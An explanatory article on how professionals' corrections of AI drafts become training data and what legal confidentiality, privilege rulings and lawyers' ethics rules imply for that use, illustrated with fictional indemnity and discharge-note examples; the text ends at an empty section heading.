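# Professional Confidentiality and the Use of Experts' Corrections to Train AI

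## How a professional's correction becomes training data

Professional confidentiality is the obligation of lawyers, doctors, accountants, therapists and members of some other occupations to keep secret what they learn while serving a client or patient. The usual reason for it is that people who need help hold back facts that might get out. Many of these professionals now use AI tools built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The tool drafts a contract clause or a clinic note, and the professional corrects it. Model developers want that correction because it shows what an expert would have written instead, but it also concerns the affairs of a client or patient.

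A *work trace*, or trace, is the record a professional's work leaves in a tool: prompts, drafts, edits, comments, ratings, and accepted and rejected suggestions. A *correction* is a trace in which the professional changes or rejects the AI's output, whether or not they give a reason. The client matter or patient record behind a trace is its *source case*. The company that runs the tool or trains its underlying model is the *provider*.

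Professionals give some feedback deliberately and some without noticing. Abridge, whose software listens to a medical visit and drafts the note, collects both kinds. Its *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* lists comments and star ratings as active feedback and clinicians' edits as passive feedback. Feedback need not include anything the user wrote. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), about a programming assistant, reports how many suggestions users accepted, dismissed or ignored, and how many of the accepted characters they kept.

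### From trace to alignment data

Developers pre-train a language model on most of its text, then shape how it behaves in post-training, using much smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. The examples, preferences and scoring rules that steer the model in post-training are its *alignment data*. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies the term beyond safety to any targeted collection that improves a skill, and describes such data as a significant competitive asset. The paper gives the sizes for OLMo 2, a model with public training data. Its pre-training text fills 22.4 terabytes, while its post-training used 939,000 examples to imitate, 378,000 preference pairs and 29,900 tasks for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

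An edited draft can be used in several of these sets. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) represents an edit as a triple (x, y, y′), where x is the context, y is the AI's draft and y′ is the user's version. The simplest method is imitation, in which the developer trains the model to make y′ more probable given x and does not use y. This works if y′ is good, but a busy user may fix only the worst sentence. A *preference pair* requires only that y′ be better than y as a response to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of y′ relative to y. The developer can also use the size of the edit, by measuring the distance between y and y′, training a model to predict this distance for new drafts, and rewarding drafts that are predicted to need little editing. In tests with simulated users, a combination of these methods did better than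 any one alone.

Comments can produce preference pairs too. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked passages they liked or disliked and said why. The model then rewrote the disliked passages from left to right, and each step gave a pair. A comment can also become a scoring rule. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a rubric, a list of written criteria, to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. An AI writes the medical rubrics from a question and an ideal answer, sorting the criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfalls. A doctor's corrected note could serve as that ideal answer. Because each criterion must make sense to a non-expert without outside information, the rubric may include details of the case.

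The largest unit is a whole task turned into a practice environment. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for law firms, used about 1,750 of these environments to train its model Tenet. Each contains a request of about 50 words, like one a partner would send an associate, a client file with the legal issues scattered across several documents, and a rubric averaging 50 pass-or-fail criteria. The model searches the file and drafts the work, and another model grades the result. Training then reinforces the attempts that scored best on each task.

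### An indemnity clause and a discharge note

Two fictional corrections show what such records look like. Words in **bold** reveal the professional's expertise, words in *italics* reveal confidential information, and words in ***bold italics*** reveal both.

A lawyer acts for Tarnbrook Pumps, a manufacturer. An AI has drafted an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses, and the lawyer rewrites it.

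| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Draft the indemnity in *Tarnbrook Pumps'* supply contract with *Corvane Chemicals*. |
| AI draft, marked as worse | Supplier shall indemnify Customer against all losses arising in connection with the Products. |
| Lawyer's edit, marked as better | Supplier shall indemnify Customer against **third-party claims for injury or property damage, to the extent caused by a defect in the Products, up to a total of** ***£2 million***. |
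| Lawyer's comment | **Never uncapped. Keep the cap within the client's insurance.** *Tarnbrook's insurer cut its cover to £2 million after the seal failures in Rotterdam, which are not public.* |

In most of this correction, the general advice is easy to separate from the confidential details. The advice on caps applies to many suppliers and can be learned without any mention of Rotterdam. The £2 million figure is harder to separate. Corvane will see it in the contract anyway, but must not learn that it is all the insurance Tarnbrook has. A reader who knows the lawyer's rule about caps can make a fair guess at Tarnbrook's cover from the figure alone.

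In the other case, a doctor corrects the discharge note of a patient with acute intermittent porphyria, a rare inherited disorder. Fasting and certain drugs can trigger attacks of severe pain in people with the disorder. Co-trimoxazole, a common antibiotic, contains a sulfonamide, which is one of those drugs.

| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Write the discharge note for *Ms R., 34, swimming teacher in Ardvale, admitted 3 March with abdominal pain*. |
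| AI draft, marked as worse | Abdominal pain, resolved. Continue co-trimoxazole for urinary infection. |
| Doctor's edit, marked as better | Attack of ***acute intermittent porphyria***, resolved. **Stop co-trimoxazole and complete the course with cefalexin. Avoid fasting.** |
| Doctor's comment | **Sulfonamides can set off attacks in** ***porphyria***. *She had been fasting before her wedding.* |

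The diagnosis is the most instructive part of this record, because without it a model trained on the record would learn to stop a routine antibiotic for no visible reason. It is also among the most revealing parts, because someone in Ardvale who reads it may recognize the swimming teacher even after her initial and age have been removed.

How much of the source case a record must include depends on how the record will be used. An example to imitate requires the prompt and the edit, and a preference pair also requires the AI's draft. A scoring rule can leave out almost all confidential detail. For example, "the cap does not exceed the supplier's insurance cover" reveals nothing about Tarnbrook. A practice environment built from the real matter would require the insurance policy and probably the letters about Rotterdam, because the AI has to find the limit in the file as part of the exercise.

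### Five points of exposure

The sentence about Rotterdam can get away from the law firm at five points: capture, storage, human review, training and later output.

The record of a correction includes more than what the lawyer types. In the set-up that Misra and colleagues describe, the context of an edit includes the existing document and application data such as a calendar. The prompts in the tables are only one line long, but a real record might hold the entire contract.

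*The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*, from the New York City Bar Association, distinguishes the provider's logs from the trained model. Answering a query does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but the query reaches the provider's servers and may be stored there. Anthropic's standard retention period for its API, which other software uses to call its models, is seven days, and commercial customers can arrange for no retention. A court can order a provider to keep existing logs past their scheduled deletion, as one did in May 2025 in copyright litigation against OpenAI.

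Then people may read the log to look for abuse, trace a fault or grade answers. This is perhaps the most obvious of the five exposures, because the reviewer learns whatever the log says about Rotterdam. Legal suppliers take this risk seriously. For example, Thomson Reuters, the legal publisher behind the AI assistant CoCounsel, has switched off its model suppliers' abuse monitoring where it can, to prevent people from reading customers' data.

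Training is a separate event, in which the provider selects records, usually filters them, and changes the model's weights. A filter that removes company names would delete "Tarnbrook" but might well leave in the seal failures. The last point is later output, when the model reveals the secret in response to another user's prompt. The Bar Association thinks this is very unlikely for something one user entered once, but Barbero and colleagues found that open models readily repeat post-training data.

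A promise not to train deals with training and later output. It does nothing about the log or its readers.

### Who wants to train on corrections

Law firms are among the keenest to train models on their own work. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* (2026) describes pilot projects in which Harvey and law firms train models on how a firm handles complex matters, possibly including how it works with one longstanding client. Kirkland & Ellis, a large American firm, is pursuing something similar with the software company Palantir. The market for such models is large, since Harvey (2026) says 80% of the Am Law 100, the highest-earning US firms, use its products.

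Artificial Lawyer doubts that firms have much distinctive knowledge to capture, because rivals see each other's documents and learn from them. It suggests that a firm's working relationship with a particular client is probably what distinguishes it. If so, the traces most worth training on are those closest to the client's secrets. A firm may train a private model solely to retain such information. In one Harvey experiment, a model was trained on about 100 million tokens (word fragments) of synthetic client matters until its weights held the fictional firm's knowledge.

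Tool makers and AI laboratories want users' corrections because hired annotators are expensive and their work needs checking, whereas users, as Misra and colleagues point out, edit because they need the result. Users also cannot list all their preferences in a prompt and may not be aware of some of them, but a lawyer's edits can reveal habits that the lawyer would never have thought to write down.

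That is a good argument for using real corrections, but it does not show that anyone needs confidential ones. Harvey calls human expert data crucial to its legal model, Tenet, and says it used no customer data. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey hired lawyers, both directly and through firms such as Mercor and Snorkel, to invent disputes and case files and grade the models' reasoning. Trained partly on this invented material, Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen tasks on Harvey's own benchmark as the model it started from. Other buyers of expert data pay professionals for work from past jobs.

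### What the providers' terms allow

Consumer accounts are the most open to use in training. OpenAI may train on an individual's ChatGPT conversations unless that person opts out (*How your data is used to improve model performance*). Anthropic has moved to the same arrangement for Claude (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). It keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* includes an exception for conversations flagged for safety review, which the company may use to help train the models that enforce its usage policy.

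Business accounts have the opposite default, with training off unless the organisation opts in. OpenAI applies this rule to inputs and outputs from its API and its business products, including ChatGPT for Healthcare. Anthropic applies it to its commercial products. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates that state's lawyers, tells them to expect training to be off by default in business-grade tools.

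The feedback button is an exception to these protections. According to the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down sends the entire conversation to Anthropic, which stores it for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic separates the conversation from the user's and customer's IDs but keeps the text. OpenAI's consumer rule is similar, and applies even to people who have opted out of training. A lawyer who gives Claude a thumbs-down over the uncapped indemnity may therefore also send Anthropic the mention of Rotterdam. Owners of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can disable the button for all their staff.

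Vendors of specialist legal tools promise more, but their terms need careful reading. Harvey's *Privacy Center* rules out using customers' documents, queries or outputs to train models or improve products, and Harvey binds its model suppliers to the same. Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) forbid training generative models on customers' material without separate written agreement, but license the company to use prompts and outputs for "evaluative purposes", with automated safeguards meant to screen out confidential content. Thomson Reuters' *Security information for CoCounsel Tax, Audit & Accounting* lists user content, prompts and outputs as used to improve the product but not to train generative models. None of these documents mentions edits by name in defining the data it covers. A rewritten clause presumably counts as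 customer content, but a click that rejects a suggestion could be classed as usage information.

Clinical tools are less uniform. Abridge is building a model with the chipmaker Nvidia. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Taps Abridge to Train AI on Real Doctor Visits* reports that the model runs on Abridge's own hardware, which limits how far patient data travels. mHealthSpot's *Abridge launches a patient-centered AI platform* describes the training data as de-identified, meaning that someone has removed or changed the details that point to a person.

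Permission under a provider's terms also applies only between the provider and its customer. Thomson Reuters' legal customers warrant that they own the prompts and documents they enter or have the consents needed to use them. A law firm that agreed in writing to training on the Tarnbrook file would be giving its own permission and vouching that it had Tarnbrook's.

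## Legal privilege, and court orders on AI tools that train on their inputs

Suppose one of Tarnbrook's pumps leaks at a Corvane plant, and Corvane sues in an American federal court. Corvane's lawyers would want to read the comment on the indemnity, because it shows that Tarnbrook knew about the Rotterdam seal failures when it signed the contract. Tarnbrook would normally withhold the comment under attorney-client privilege or the work-product doctrine. Since February 2026, American judges have been deciding how those protections apply when the text also passes through an AI provider's servers.

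### Privilege, work product and waiver

*Privilege* protects a communication between a client and a lawyer if they intend it to be confidential, keep it confidential, and make it to obtain or give legal advice. Judge Jed Rakoff of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York set out these three conditions in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). Courts read them narrowly because every successful claim keeps relevant evidence out of a case. Privilege covers the communication but not the facts in it, so Corvane could still question Tarnbrook's managers about Rotterdam.

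*Work product* is material prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial. In civil cases, the federal rule covers documents that a party or its lawyer prepares, and it doesn't require any communication. But a lawyer negotiating an ordinary supply contract is not usually preparing for a lawsuit, so privilege is probably the only protection for the comment on the indemnity.

That matters because privilege is much easier to lose than work product protection. *Waiver* is the loss of either protection through the holder's own conduct, usually disclosure. Voluntarily telling an outsider is generally enough to waive privilege, whereas work product protection survives unless the disclosure goes to an adversary or is likely to reach one. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan collects the authorities for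 this difference. The rules differ because privilege protects a confidence, which ends when the client shares it with outsiders, while work product doctrine protects one side's preparation from the other side, which telling a neutral outsider does not harm. An AI provider is an outsider in nearly every legal matter but is rarely an adversary.

### Bradley Heppner's reports

In October 2025 a grand jury indicted Bradley Heppner, a company executive, on charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Heppner had used Claude to write reports on his possible defence before the indictment, but after he had received a subpoena and knew that he was the target of the investigation. He typed in some things that his lawyers had told him, and later shared the reports with them. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 of these documents. His lawyers claimed that the documents were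 privileged but conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

Rakoff ruled for the government on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later. He knew of no earlier case on the question.

Rakoff's simplest ground for rejecting the claim was that Claude is not a lawyer. A discussion of the law between two non-lawyers is not privileged, and he thought that alone was enough to defeat the claim. Some commentators had argued that typing into an AI tool is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. He answered that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either, and that privilege requires a trusting relationship with a human professional who owes duties to the client and is subject to discipline.

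Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential. Users of Claude consent to Anthropic's privacy policy. Under the version he cited, Anthropic collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them to train Claude, and reserved the right to disclose them to third parties, including regulators. It could disclose personal data in connection with litigation even without a subpoena.

Rakoff said that Heppner's purpose was perhaps a closer call, since his lawyers maintained that he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But Heppner had done so on his own initiative, so Rakoff asked whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. Heppner could not make the reports privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards.

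The training term was therefore only one of several facts bearing on confidentiality, and Heppner would have lost even without it because Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff did not ask whether Anthropic had actually trained on the reports. Anthropic's reserved right to disclose them seems at least as important to his reasoning, because it bears directly on who might read them, and it still applies when a user switches training off. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that business accounts often rule out training but still let the provider disclose information in response to legal requests.

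Rakoff wrote in a footnote that even if some of what Heppner typed into Claude had been privileged when he learned it, he waived the privilege by typing it in, as he would have by telling any other outsider. This is the most worrying passage for law firms, because lawyers' prompts and comments are full of privileged information.

But a lawyer who corrects a draft is in a different position from Heppner. Rakoff said that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a highly trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent, whom privilege can cover. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) stresses that the court did not decide such a case. The National Law Review considers the most important case to be a represented party's use of business AI at a lawyer's direction, and that case is still unresolved. Privilege also belongs to the client,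 and Heppner was a client who entered the material himself. If Tarnbrook's lawyer pastes in the Rotterdam story without telling Tarnbrook, it is not obvious that Tarnbrook has waived privilege.

Heppner's work-product claim failed because his lawyers had neither written the reports nor asked for them, and the reports did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. A lawyer would rarely face this problem. Rakoff regards the doctrine as a protection for lawyers' thinking, and he openly disagreed with a 2021 ruling from his own district that had extended it further. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, which defends the decision, overstates it by describing it as finding a waiver of both privilege and work-product protection. Rakoff found that Heppner had waived privilege, but held that he had never had work-product protection.

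### "Tools, not persons"

Patti signed his order in *Warner* on the day that Rakoff ruled from the bench. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The defendants demanded everything about her use of AI tools in connection with the lawsuit, and Patti denied the demand. He held that it came too late, that the material was of little or no relevance, and that even if it had been open to discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), it was protected as Warner's work product.

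The defendants argued that she had waived this protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that waiver requires disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one. He added that AI programs are "tools, not persons", though he acknowledged that administrators might be behind them. He also agreed with Warner that the defendants' theory would destroy work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment.

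The two rulings are easier to reconcile than the comparison of AI to a typewriter or a person suggests, because Patti did not decide anything about attorney-client privilege, and one of the cases he cites states the ordinary rule that voluntary disclosure to a third party waives it. The judges do disagree about whether a party's own preparation counts as work product without a lawyer's involvement, although Rakoff was deciding a criminal case and Patti a civil one. Patti's phrase is weakest where it mentions administrators. A word processor on a laptop has none, whereas a provider's staff may be able to read a log and a court can order the provider to produce it. In *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues*, McGuireWoods expects disputes over work product to focus mainly on providers' confidentiality terms.

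Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado took up that point in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), another employment case in which the plaintiff had no lawyer. She accepted that the popular AI systems collect users' data for training and other purposes, but held that this does not automatically waive work-product protection. She reasoned that nearly all electronic communication passes through some third party, and that nobody thinks having a Gmail account forfeits all privacy. The cases she cited in support concern police searches, which she acknowledged is a wholly different area of law. She also thought an adversary was highly unlikely to obtain the material without legal process to compel it, but that exception is large because adversaries in a lawsuit usually obtain material through legal process.

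### Training bans in protective orders

Braswell was more protective of the other side's information. Parties in discovery must give each other documents they would rather keep secret, and a *protective order* limits what the recipient may do with them. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) reports that judges have been using these orders to control how AI tools handle data, while leaving the harder questions of privilege and waiver open.

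The strictest approach is a complete ban. Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* cites *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council*, in which a Minnesota federal court in July 2025 forbade the parties to upload confidential data to any generative AI platform. Braswell's order in *Morgan* instead lets a party put the other side's confidential information into an AI tool, but only if a contract prevents the provider from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model. The contract must also bar the provider from disclosing inputs to third parties, except where delivering the service requires it, and must let the party have the information deleted on request. The party has to keep written proof of these terms.

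This is a rule about contracts, so a setting that a user can switch off would not satisfy it unless the provider were also bound. As worded, it seems to permit storage for purposes other than training, and it does not expressly ban review by the provider's staff, although the plaintiff had proposed such a ban. Braswell admitted that her clause would rule out most, if not all, free and cheap AI tools for confidential material, and that this disadvantages people without lawyers, who are unlikely to be able to pay for business accounts. The plaintiff also had to name any AI tool into which he had already put confidential information.

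A few days earlier, Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had gone further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc.* Residents near a chemical plant were suing its past and present owners over toxic emissions. An existing order barred the parties from using confidential information to train any AI tool, except one used only in that lawsuit, and even then they had to destroy the information when the case ended. The companies asked Mitchell to extend these restrictions to everything produced in discovery, confidential or not, and she agreed.

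The companies' central argument was that a document cannot practically be returned or deleted after an open AI tool has trained on it. Parties sometimes hand over a privileged document by mistake and demand it back, and they usually have to delete what they received once a case ends. The residents called the argument speculative and pointed out that the existing order allowed them to post the same non-confidential documents on a public website. That is a good objection, because posting a document online publishes it far more directly than training a model on it does. Mitchell answered that AI tools could become a central repository, making information available on a scale not seen before, and that the residents had never directly addressed the problem of getting data back. She had no expert affidavit on that problem. *Jeffries* therefore shows that a judge found the argument good enough for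 an order managing discovery, but it is not much evidence about what models retain.

The same court's form order, published with its *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders*, includes an optional paragraph on AI. It requires a party that submits confidential information to an AI tool to use the tool in a secure environment, to ensure that it can delete the information when the case ends, and to prevent unauthorised people from accessing the information or the tool's results. The paragraph does not mention training, but training could easily breach the deletion requirement. The form also restricts the use of confidential information to prosecuting or defending the lawsuit, which rules out using it to improve a commercial model.

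Another paragraph of the form comes close to describing what model developers want from lawyers. After a case ends, lawyers may keep work product that draws on the other side's confidential documents, as long as it does not copy substantial portions word for word. They may use it again in later litigation if doing so discloses nothing confidential. The form thus treats what a lawyer learns from a case separately from the documents. But the permission covers only lawyers' use in later cases and does not extend to a provider.

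### An agent with access to the folder

Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that a party to a Kansas case tested the AI paragraph that year. Airbnb was suing Alan Tillman, who represented himself, over a trademark. Their version of the paragraph required anyone who intended to submit confidential material to an AI tool to certify the safeguards in writing first. Tillman kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own hard drive and gave Codex, an AI agent connected to his ChatGPT account, access to the folder. He told Airbnb's lawyers, "Nothing has been uploaded."

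Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled on 2 December 2026 that Tillman had nonetheless submitted the files. He conceded that the program had reviewed an expert's report, and she could see no meaning of "submitting" that excluded giving it access to all the documents. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing the sanctions motion, but she refused to ban AI from the whole case or strike the filings it had helped him write.

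Tillman had at least a Business-level account throughout the case, so the ruling is not limited to people who use free chatbots. He said he could delete his own folder but could not certify what the provider kept or backed up. Most law firms would be in the same position unless their contract specified what the provider keeps. The decision also widens what counts as handing over a source case. A lawyer who corrects one clause with an agent that can read the whole Tarnbrook folder may have submitted the insurer's letters too, even without pasting them in.

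### Why the log matters more than the model

The *Jeffries* argument concerns information absorbed into a model during training, but in practice litigants seek records. Prosecutors wanted the documents from Heppner's home, and Warner's opponents wanted her prompts and outputs. A log contains the exact words, often with the date and the account. To learn about Rotterdam from a model's weights, Corvane would have to guess what to ask and then show that the model had not made up its answer.

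The May 2025 preservation order in the copyright litigation between OpenAI and copyright owners meant that logs could be kept for longer than users expected, although ordinary ChatGPT users were not parties to the case. In a further order of 5 January 2026, which Rakoff quotes in *Heppner*, the court said that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to the platform and that the platform "retains in the normal course of its business". On that reasoning, retaining a conversation weakens the user's claim to privacy, whether or not anyone trains on it.

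Courts can order chat logs released to the public, not only to the opposing party. Owen (2026), in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, reports that a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to make public the conversations of an 18-year-old who had killed eight people in a Canadian town. Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing the company, which had fought to keep the logs secret. The facts are very different from those of a supply contract, but they show that a court can order a log released even when the provider objects.

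Expert witnesses who keep few or no records of their AI prompts, in order to protect confidentiality, may be unable to produce what a court requires. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a pollution case, *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, in which an expert witness's team used GPT-4o, in a dedicated business environment, to decide which of many documents she should read. In November 2026 a federal judge in Connecticut upheld an order to disclose the prompts, partly because they were part of the basis for her opinions, which the rules require an expert to reveal. No complete record of the prompts existed.

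### The indemnity under three accounts

The final wording of the indemnity is not privileged under any account, because the lawyer sends it to Corvane. Tarnbrook needs to protect the comment instead, because it combines the lawyer's advice with what the client said in confidence.

If the lawyer wrote that comment in a consumer account, Corvane would have a strong argument from *Heppner*. Tarnbrook could reply that a lawyer typed it to advise a client, which answers much of what Rakoff said about lawyers and purpose, but not what he said about confidentiality. Opting out of training would help somewhat, but the provider would still hold the comment under terms that let it disclose data. The comment would be safer in the same account if the lawyer had written it a year later to prepare for Corvane's lawsuit, because it would then be work product. Under the reasoning in *Warner* and *Morgan*,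 giving work product to a neutral provider would not waive its protection.

Tarnbrook's case is strongest with a business account that has training turned off. The provider has promised to use the comment only to deliver the service, and the lawyer can compare the provider to an outside specialist working under the lawyer's direction. No court in these cases has accepted that comparison as grounds for privilege, and the provider may still have to answer a subpoena. One click on the feedback button can also undo the provider's promise, so a firm handling the other side's confidential documents under an order like the one in *Morgan* would be wise to disable the button first.

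Turning training on weakens the comparison with a specialist. An accountant who helps a lawyer advise Tarnbrook may not use what he learns for his other customers, but a provider that trains a general model on the comment does roughly that. The firm would also have chosen this use, rather than overlooked it in a consumer policy. A court could still find that privilege survives, perhaps because no person outside the firm read the comment, but Tarnbrook would rely on an argument that these judges have not tested. A model used only for Tarnbrook's case is easier to defend. The order in *Jeffries* let the parties train such a tool on confidential information, as long as they destroyed the information at the end.

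### Protection from evidence is not permission to train

All of this concerns what Corvane can obtain or use in a lawsuit. If a court holds the comment to be fully privileged, Corvane cannot obtain it, but the ruling does not settle whether the firm was entitled to give the comment to a provider or whether the provider may train on it. A loss of privilege does not permit the sharing or the training either. The £2 million cap is not privileged against Corvane, because Corvane has read it, but Tarnbrook may still want to keep it from every other customer it negotiates with.

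Protective orders do restrict use, but they bind only the people in one lawsuit, and they protect the documents one side receives from the other. The clause in *Morgan* stops each party from feeding its opponent's secrets to a model that trains on them, but it doesn't stop a law firm from doing the same with its own client's secrets. Whether a firm may do that depends on the lawyer's duties to the client, which apply even if nobody sues. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI addresses those duties.

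## The lawyer's duty of confidentiality

Each American state sets its own rules of professional conduct for lawyers, and most base them on the Model Rules drafted by the American Bar Association (ABA). Model Rule 1.6 forbids a lawyer to reveal information relating to the representation of a client. The main exceptions are when the client gives informed consent or has impliedly authorised the disclosure by asking for work that requires it.

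### Wider than privilege

Unlike privilege, Rule 1.6 protects all information relating to the representation, "whatever its source", and it applies outside legal proceedings too. The American Bar Association ethics committee's *Confidentiality Obligations of Lawyers Posting to Listservs* (2024), also known as Opinion 511, states that a lawyer may not reveal even a public transcript of a hearing at which the lawyer represented the client. The client's identity is generally protected too. A lawyer who talks about an old case at a party breaches the duty if a listener could identify the client, even if the story does no harm.

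So the £2 million cap is confidential even though Corvane has a signed copy of it. Tarnbrook's lawyer may not pass the figure to anyone else without authority.

The duty also starts before a client hires the lawyer and continues after the work ends. Under Rule 1.18, a lawyer owes much the same secrecy to someone who came for a consultation and then hired another firm. Rule 1.9(c) protects former clients, and the duty survives a client's death, according to *§6.2 Scope of the Ethical Duty of Confidentiality*, a chapter on the rules in Washington State. A law firm is therefore no freer to train AI on its closed files than on its open ones.

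Implied authority lets the lawyer send the indemnity to Corvane, since nobody can negotiate a contract without showing it to the other side. It probably also covers drafting the clause with an AI tool. But the ABA's committee ties this authority to the client's own objectives, and training the provider's next model doesn't help Tarnbrook, whose contract will be signed long before that model exists. A provider that wants to train on the lawyer's corrections therefore needs either Tarnbrook's consent or an argument that the training reveals nothing.

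### Revealing and using

The Model Rules are more lenient about using a client's information than about revealing it. Rule 1.8(b) forbids a lawyer to use a current client's information to the client's disadvantage without informed consent. Rule 1.9(c) gives former clients the same protection, except for information that has become generally known. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V* points out that a lawyer may use what a former client said as long as the use does not disadvantage that client.

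In *Lawyers as Fiduciaries*, Buhai (2009) imagines a lawyer who is helping a client buy land for a shopping centre. The lawyer learns that the plot next door is for sale and knows it will rise in value once the client builds. Buhai thinks the Model Rules probably let him buy it without telling the client, because the client has shown no interest in that plot. The law of agency, which governs anyone who acts on another's behalf, would forbid an estate agent to do the same. She concludes that the Model Rules mainly govern discipline, and that a lawyer who satisfies them can still be liable for disloyalty.

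The Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers, an influential summary of American law, takes a position between the two. Section 60 forbids uses that disadvantage the client. It also requires a lawyer who profits from confidential information "other than in the practice of law" to give the profits to the client, even if the client has lost nothing. The drafters wanted to remove the temptation to use the information in the hope that no harm would follow. They exempted the practice of law because lawyers routinely and properly use what they learned from one client to help the next.

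This exemption covers a firm that uses its past edits to draft better contracts for new clients, because that is practising law. It does not cover selling the edits to a model developer, and section 60 would give the firm's clients a claim to the proceeds. Accepting a discount on the developer's software in return for the edits looks much like a sale.

English law restricts the use of client information more strictly than American law. In *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v KPMG* (1999), the House of Lords held that a solicitor may use a former client's confidential information only with the client's consent or for the client's benefit. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code requires solicitors to keep the affairs of current and former clients confidential unless the client consents or the law requires or permits disclosure, and the Bar Standards Board makes confidentiality a core duty of barristers.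 The code of the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) covers all information that a lawyer learns in the course of professional activity, with no time limit. The House of Lords' test is the hardest of these to meet for a firm that wants to train AI on old files, because without consent the use must benefit the former client, whereas an American firm need only show that the use does no harm.

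### The ABA's argument for consent

The ABA's ethics committee applied the American rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published on 29 July 2024. Muchman (2024), a member of the committee, summarises it. Its central argument concerns "self-learning" tools, which learn from what users enter, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A lawyer must protect all information relating to a representation.
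2. A self-learning tool draws on what one user enters when it answers later users.
3. It may therefore reveal one client's information to a lawyer who is working for another client, even if only one firm's lawyers use the tool.
4. That lawyer may not realise where the information came from, and may show it to the other client or file it in court.
5. Nobody can easily estimate how likely this is, because it is uncertain what happens to information once it is in the tool.
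6. So the lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering the information.

The third and fourth steps are the most original, because lawyers in the same firm may normally discuss clients with each other. They may not when a client has restricted its information to particular lawyers, or when the firm has set up an *ethical wall*, which keeps the lawyers on one matter away from the files and staff of another, usually because the clients' interests conflict. A self-learning tool could pass information across the wall without anyone deciding to breach it.

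The second step is weaker. A tool may "learn" by searching stored documents, by keeping notes on earlier conversations, or by training on those conversations, and these methods carry very different risks. A tool that searches old prompts can reproduce them exactly. Whether a trained model repeats a particular sentence depends on what it has memorised, which the committee did not examine. The committee asked only whether the tool's output *could* lead to disclosure, directly or indirectly. Two months earlier, in Opinion 511, it had set a higher threshold by asking whether disclosure was reasonably likely.

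The lawyer doesn't need consent if they enter nothing about the client, for example when asking for general ideas. When consent is needed, the committee expects the lawyer to give the client a real explanation. The table applies the committee's requirements to the indemnity, assuming the provider wants to train on the whole correction. The last row comes from the Model Rules' general definition of informed consent.

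| What the lawyer must explain | What Tarnbrook would hear |
|---|---|
| Why the firm is using the tool | It drafts contracts faster, and the provider improves it with lawyers' edits. |
| What information the firm will disclose | The cap, the limit of Tarnbrook's insurance and the seal failures in Rotterdam. |
| How others might use it against the client | A customer could refuse to buy, or demand a separate guarantee. |
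| How likely later users are to gain access to it | The lawyer's best judgement, with the reasons for it. |
| How the tool benefits the representation | Drafting with it saves time. Training on the correction brings Tarnbrook almost nothing. |
| What the reasonable alternatives are | The same tool with training turned off. |

A client that heard all this would have little reason to agree unless the firm or the provider offered something in return. The committee rejected standard consent clauses in engagement letters as insufficient, though clients' likely reluctance may be why such clauses are tempting. Tarnbrook signs the letter before its lawyer has heard of Rotterdam, so it cannot know from a general permission to use AI what it would be giving away. In Opinion 511 the committee accepted that a client may consent in advance, but warned that the lawyer may be unable to give enough detail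 until there is an actual message to consider. A lawyer also generally may not treat a client's silence as consent.

Detailed explanations may not help clients as much as the committee hopes. Zuva, which makes contract-analysis software, describes what happened when its chief executive sold an earlier company, Kira, in 2021. The buyer's lawyers sent a form disclosing that they would review Kira's contracts with cloud-based AI, which turned out to be Kira's own product. He agreed at once and could not see what anyone had gained from the notice. But he was the seller, not the law firm's client, and he understood the product far better than most clients would.

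### Whether a ban on training is enough

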